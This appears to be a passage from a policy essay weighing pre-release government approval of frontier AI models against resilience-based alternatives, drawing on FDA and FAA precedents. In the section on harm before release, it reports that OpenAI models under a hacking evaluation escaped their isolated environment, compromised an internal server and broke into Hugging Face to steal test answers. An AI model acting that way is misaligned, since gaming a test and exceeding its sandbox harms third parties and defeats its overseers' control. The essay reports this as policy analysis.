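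Anthropic's framework, from the same month, would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and forbid it from favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to a model's abilities or test results. Those safeguards would protect developers from arbitrary decisions even without the company's further proposal to stop the agency from using its own judgement of the risk. The FAA, for example, judges evidence for itself but still has to apply published rules.

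### From approving models to limiting the pace

By autumn 2026 Amodei no longer thought that checks on finished models were enough. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, while rejecting a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton sets them out:

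1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, carry out mandatory tests. The government can block the training and internal use of a model as well as its release.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
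5. The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle moves Anthropic's position closer to Salvador's. The four violations in the June framework mostly concerned released models, but a company can train a dangerous model and use it for months before releasing it. Even under this principle, the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before blocking anything, so the developer could proceed by default.

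Embedded evaluators could reduce the problem of late evidence. An evaluator who sits in on safety decisions may notice that a team has dropped an awkward test, which a reviewer of finished reports might never learn. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence encouraged other companies to do the same. But evaluators who work among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions.

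The last two principles address the pace of development, which no approval regime for individual products does. The FAA does not limit how many new airliners appear in a year, as long as each is safe. Amodei worries that a model can speed up the development of its successor, so safety researchers could fall further and further behind even if each model passes its tests. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment methods.

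Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each model and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. If help from AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same waits could lengthen it by up to 47 and 300 percent. A fixed wait therefore restrains development most when development is fastest, and a regulator can enforce it without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

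The gap between 14 days and 60 or 90 days shows why Amodei wants a law. A company that waits longer than its competitors falls behind them, and he writes that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. The law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If a regulator compared each model only with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each just under the threshold.

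## Objections to approving AI models before release, and the replies

Amodei's November principles would extend government checks to training and internal use. Critics of approval at release had already pointed out that harm can occur at those stages. They also object that AI models keep changing, that delay also harms people, that foreign developers will escape the rule, and that large companies and politicians will abuse it.

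### Harm before anyone can buy the model

A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to be seized and put to some other use, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that this is more likely with an unreleased AI model. A check at release does not prevent theft of the model or its use by its developer.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it used only internally. It ran both in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that they were trying to steal the answers to the test.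 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that the attack had come from its test.

There were warning signs before the attack. In May, OpenAI's agents began using an internal server to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised that server and caused an outage. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company was therefore supervising its most capable model less closely than the models it sold.

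The obvious reply is to start the checks earlier, as approval regimes for other products already do. The FDA can object to a drug trial before it begins. American laboratories that hold anthrax must register with the government and admit inspectors, whatever they plan to do with it. A regulator could similarly require approval of the facility, its isolation from the internet and its monitoring before a developer switches off any safeguards for a dangerous AI test. Such a rule would fit the July incident better than a rule about finished models.

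Earlier checks also have weaknesses. Before training, a regulator has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and it also has to know that the model exists. Carpenter and Ezell think the owners of large data centres could probably detect a big training run, but seeing what a company does with the resulting model requires people inside the company. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. The OpenAI models also escaped during the kind of test that an approval regime would require more of.

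This objection defeats a rule that applies only at release, but it doesn't support leaving developers alone. Anyone persuaded by it should want a broader regime or, if that can't work, some limit on building such models in the first place.

### A product that keeps changing

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an AI model is as stable a product as a drug. Every pill of an FDA-approved drug contains the same molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients add up to evidence about a single product. Developers retrain AI models, customers fine-tune them on their own data, and programmers connect them to tools that let them do more, so an incident report about one version may be of little use in judging the next.

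General-purpose AI also has many more uses than a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, contrasts a pill designed for a specific use with a general-purpose tool that has endless safe uses and some dangerous ones. The AI Now Institute, which thinks regulators have much to learn from the FDA, partly agrees. It says companies seldom make specific claims about their general-purpose systems, so a regulator has little to test the systems against.

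Aircraft and drugs change after approval too, and their regulators sort the changes by how much they could matter.

| Change | Aircraft design (FAA) | Drug (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The company approves it by a method the FAA accepts | The company describes it in an annual report |
| Moderate | No separate class | The company notifies the FDA, and for many changes waits 30 days |
| Major | The FAA must approve it | The FDA must approve it before the company sells the changed drug |
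| Effectively a new product | New type certificate | New application |

Approving changes to existing products is a large part of what agencies that approve products before release do. For every type certificate data sheet the FAA issued in the five years to 2017, it approved nearly four changes to existing designs. Since the end of 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, such as retraining a device's software on new data. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without applying again. An AI regulator could approve a range of updates in the same way, on condition that the developer repeats certain tests after each one.

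Sorting changes this way works because engineers can usually predict what a change will affect. It fails when they predict wrongly, as when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds without changing its safety classification. Predictions about changes to AI models are much less reliable. A short round of fine-tuning can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, and the person doing it may be a customer without the money or inside knowledge to test the result.

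AI's endless uses are less of an obstacle to approval before release than they seem, since doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA has never assessed, and often do. But the doctor is responsible for that choice. AI Now notes that physicians and insurers act as a second safeguard after the FDA, and that AI has no equivalent professions.

A regulator that approves a changing product also has to keep the company working on safety after the sale. Drug companies have a poor record of such work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 studies that companies had promised to carry out on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. An AI regulator that relied on retesting would need to penalize companies that skipped it.

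*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Inspectors could then examine how a company tests, secures and updates everything it builds, and nobody would have to decide when an update becomes a new model. But the regulator's veto would be weaker, because suspending a whole company is so drastic that a regulator would hardly ever do it, whereas it might well hold back one model. The two approaches combine reasonably well. A supervised company could handle routine updates itself, and a large jump in ability would get a separate review.

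### What a delay costs, and who pays

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had said the Trump administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. The essay uses the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and then took years more to approve for high blood pressure. It cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could be worse, because the delay would hold up diagnosis, drug discovery, software security and much else at once, and nobody could name the people the model would have saved.

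Supporters of slower development also take this objection seriously. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

One objection is that a review could take up too much of a model's lifespan. The essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically lasts. This comparison overstates the problem, because the drug figure includes discovery and years of trials, while the FDA's own review usually takes six to ten months. But even a ten-month review would take up most or all of a model's lifespan. A 60-day review would take up 13 to 20 percent.

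The total loss from delay depends heavily on whether the review holds up work on the next model. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and each review takes three. If the company can build the next model during the review, the public gets every model three months late and has received eight models after three years instead of nine. If the company must wait for approval before using one model to help build the next, each cycle takes seven months and the public has received five. The checks on internal use that answer the objection about early harm therefore also increase the loss from delay, though Amodei sees that slowdown as part of the purpose.

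During a review, the public goes without whatever the new model would add to the one already on sale, which may be very little or a great deal. Suppose the new model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. If those treatments arrived three months late, 25,000 more people would die. The loss would be smaller if promising drugs were already waiting for clinical trials, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat as a real bottleneck in medicine. But the review would save more than 25,000 lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people by more than 0.25 percentage points. A review with weak tests might not reduce the risk that much.

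Nobody has good figures for how much harm approval would prevent or how much benefit it would delay. AI Now complains that policymakers have studied the risks of AI systems much more than whether the systems work, and it wants developers to show what benefits they offer. Critics of delay ought to welcome that demand, since they need such evidence to estimate what people would lose by waiting.

In software security, delay does harm sooner. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reported that analysts investigating the July attack switched to a Chinese model because of the guardrails on commercial models. Willison saw this as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts the people who defend software.

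A regulator can reduce this harm by giving defenders access first, which even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls reasonable. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It released a model of the same class to everyone in June, with extra safeguards. During the two months of restricted access, the selected organisations could still fix their flaws, but the delay harmed those left out. Small hospitals and schools are the least likely to be selected. Including more organisations would help them, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

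A delay of weeks seems acceptable if the review is reasonably effective and defenders and medical researchers get early access to the model. The comparison with the FDA is much more worrying when a review has no fixed deadline.

### Models beyond the regulator's reach

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would be hard to enforce because people with bad intentions can ignore the rule and training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system of fixed quality fell 44-fold. They estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for under $1 million. They thought licensing would work for a few years at most, and that policing everyone after that would require extraordinary surveillance.

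*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that keeping dangerous abilities scarce would require restricting models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and even paid access to models on company servers.

Current estimates support the shorter figure. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking ability, the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the gap at six to seven months.

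These gaps are uncomfortably close to the length of a review. If an American regulator reviewed a new model for three months, the model might have no lead over Kimi's successor by the time it went on sale. In hacking, it would still be three or four months ahead.

A partial reply is that approval laws bind foreigners who want customers in the country. A Swiss drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and a law could likewise forbid American businesses and cloud providers from running an unapproved foreign model. Most companies would obey, but criminals, whose use of the model matters most, would not.

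Governments that controlled advanced chips could also slow the largest foreign AI projects, though they would have less influence over projects that needed fewer chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium, and that computing power comes closest. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips.

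The objection is also stronger for deliberate misuse than for laboratory accidents. A domestic rule does almost nothing to stop a terrorist from using an AI model if an equally capable one is available on a public website. But a laboratory that takes more care reduces the risk of an accident there, whatever its competitors do. For example, OpenAI ran its July test with weak isolation even though no foreign rival forced it to.

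One country's approval rule can postpone the danger of misuse by a few months. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that a single attack might kill millions of people but still rejects a strategy of keeping capable models from becoming widely available. An agreement among the few countries that can build frontier models could delay the danger longer. Without such an agreement, how much an approval rule helps against misuse depends on what defenders do in those months.

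### Capture and favouritism

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public. Critics on both the right and the left have accused Anthropic of this. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Sacks had already argued that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (the exchange is in Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*), and said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that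 Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow.

The suspicion of regulatory capture predates Anthropic's plans. When Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan said the industry's lobbying for licences could be seen as capture. They expected licensing to leave a handful of companies in control of the best models.

One meaning of "capture" is rules that keep competitors out, and evidence from industries that already need approval gives the critics some support here. A $500 million application like the one for NuScale's nuclear reactor would equal 5 percent of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on AI, but ten times the entire budget of a start-up with $50 million. AI Now also accepts that heavy documentation could burden smaller firms more. Lawmakers can limit the damage with size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. A start-up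 would then face the cost only when it was about to become a serious competitor, though that timing would still help incumbents.

Capture can also mean a regulator that goes easy on the companies it knows. The FAA's deference to Boeing over the 737 MAX looks like an example. But fear of blame has often made the FDA stricter, and the NRC changed its demands on half-built reactors, which a captured agency would be unlikely to do. The FAA oversees one dominant American maker of large airliners, while the FDA deals with hundreds of drug companies. Frontier AI looks more like airliners, with a few companies that the government regards as national assets, so leniency is probably the greater danger.

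As for Anthropic's motives, a rule that slowed every company equally would protect whichever company was ahead, but it would also reduce that company's sales. Sacks says companies can slow down by themselves, but one that did so alone could lose ground to its competitors, and an agreement among competitors to slow down together might break antitrust law. Judging the proposals clause by clause seems more useful than judging motives. Anthropic's options include assigning evaluators to companies at random, which makes capture harder, and barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which makes capture easier.

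Officials can also abuse approval for political ends. They already have some of this power, as the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models showed. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

An approval statute could limit this discretion but not remove it, because an official could punish a company by withholding a decision, which would keep its model off the market and leave it no order to appeal. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. If the model may then go on sale without approval, the law repeats a flaw of the 1938 drug law. If the model stays blocked, the company can ask a judge to order a decision, but the model could be obsolete after a year in court. A middle course would be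 to make the agency publicly explain every late decision and refund the company's fees, which would embarrass officials without releasing anything dangerous.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects on free speech grounds, likening approval to prior restraint (requiring government permission before publication), which the US First Amendment almost always forbids. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation. It argues that procedure is a bigger problem, because the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. A licence based on whether a model helps with weapons would presumably be easier to defend in court than one based on the model's political opinions.

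### Resilience instead of licensing

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An approval statute would do the first two but would pass through normal lawmaking, so by their measure it is less extraordinary than an emergency order.

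Opponents of approval cite computer security as their main precedent. On the early internet, worms caused billions of dollars of damage and teenagers took down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and learning to distribute fixes faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Later, automated tools became far better than any human at finding certain kinds of flaw. Anyone could use these tools for free, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems.

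To prevent biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would target the steps an attacker takes after getting advice from a chatbot. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures work even if the attacker used a foreign model, a downloaded model or no model, which is a large advantage over any domestic approval rule.

They say this hasn't happened because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at, whereas restricting a few companies is easy to justify and needs only the executive branch. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of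 American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

The two sides have also moved closer together. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan dismissed licensing as infeasible. In the Knight essay, they concede that testing before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were writing that resilience "must become central" within a broad set of defences, and they agreed that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They still expect very capable models to stay widely available.

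The computer-security precedent is limited when the harm could be catastrophic. Society survived the early computer worms and learned from them, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Screening DNA orders also does little about a model that escapes its developer's control. The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists predicted a much lower risk of epidemics, but they assumed both DNA screening and better safeguards on models.

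Supporters of approval also argue that the process would improve understanding of AI even if it never blocked a model. AI Now writes that before the FDA existed, the drug industry was about as opaque as the AI industry is today. The agency's demands forced companies to produce research and records, and a field of expertise grew up around them. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also bases its proposal on the FDA. It calls for approval at several points in a model's life, with the burden of proof on the developer.

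A disclosure law can also force a company to reveal information, but it leaves the company more freedom to choose which tests to run. Carpenter and Ezell explain that if a regulator can refuse approval, a company whose profits depend on its next product will run the tests the regulator wants, to the regulator's standard, because it can't sell the product otherwise.

Evidence from a review before release could be very useful to the people building resilience. Someone who maintains a power grid's software would like some months' notice of what the next model can break into before attackers get it, and the review is a natural time to find out. The knowledge still has to reach organisations that can act on it. A small hospital with no security staff would be as easy to attack after a three-month review as before, unless someone had used those months to fix its systems.
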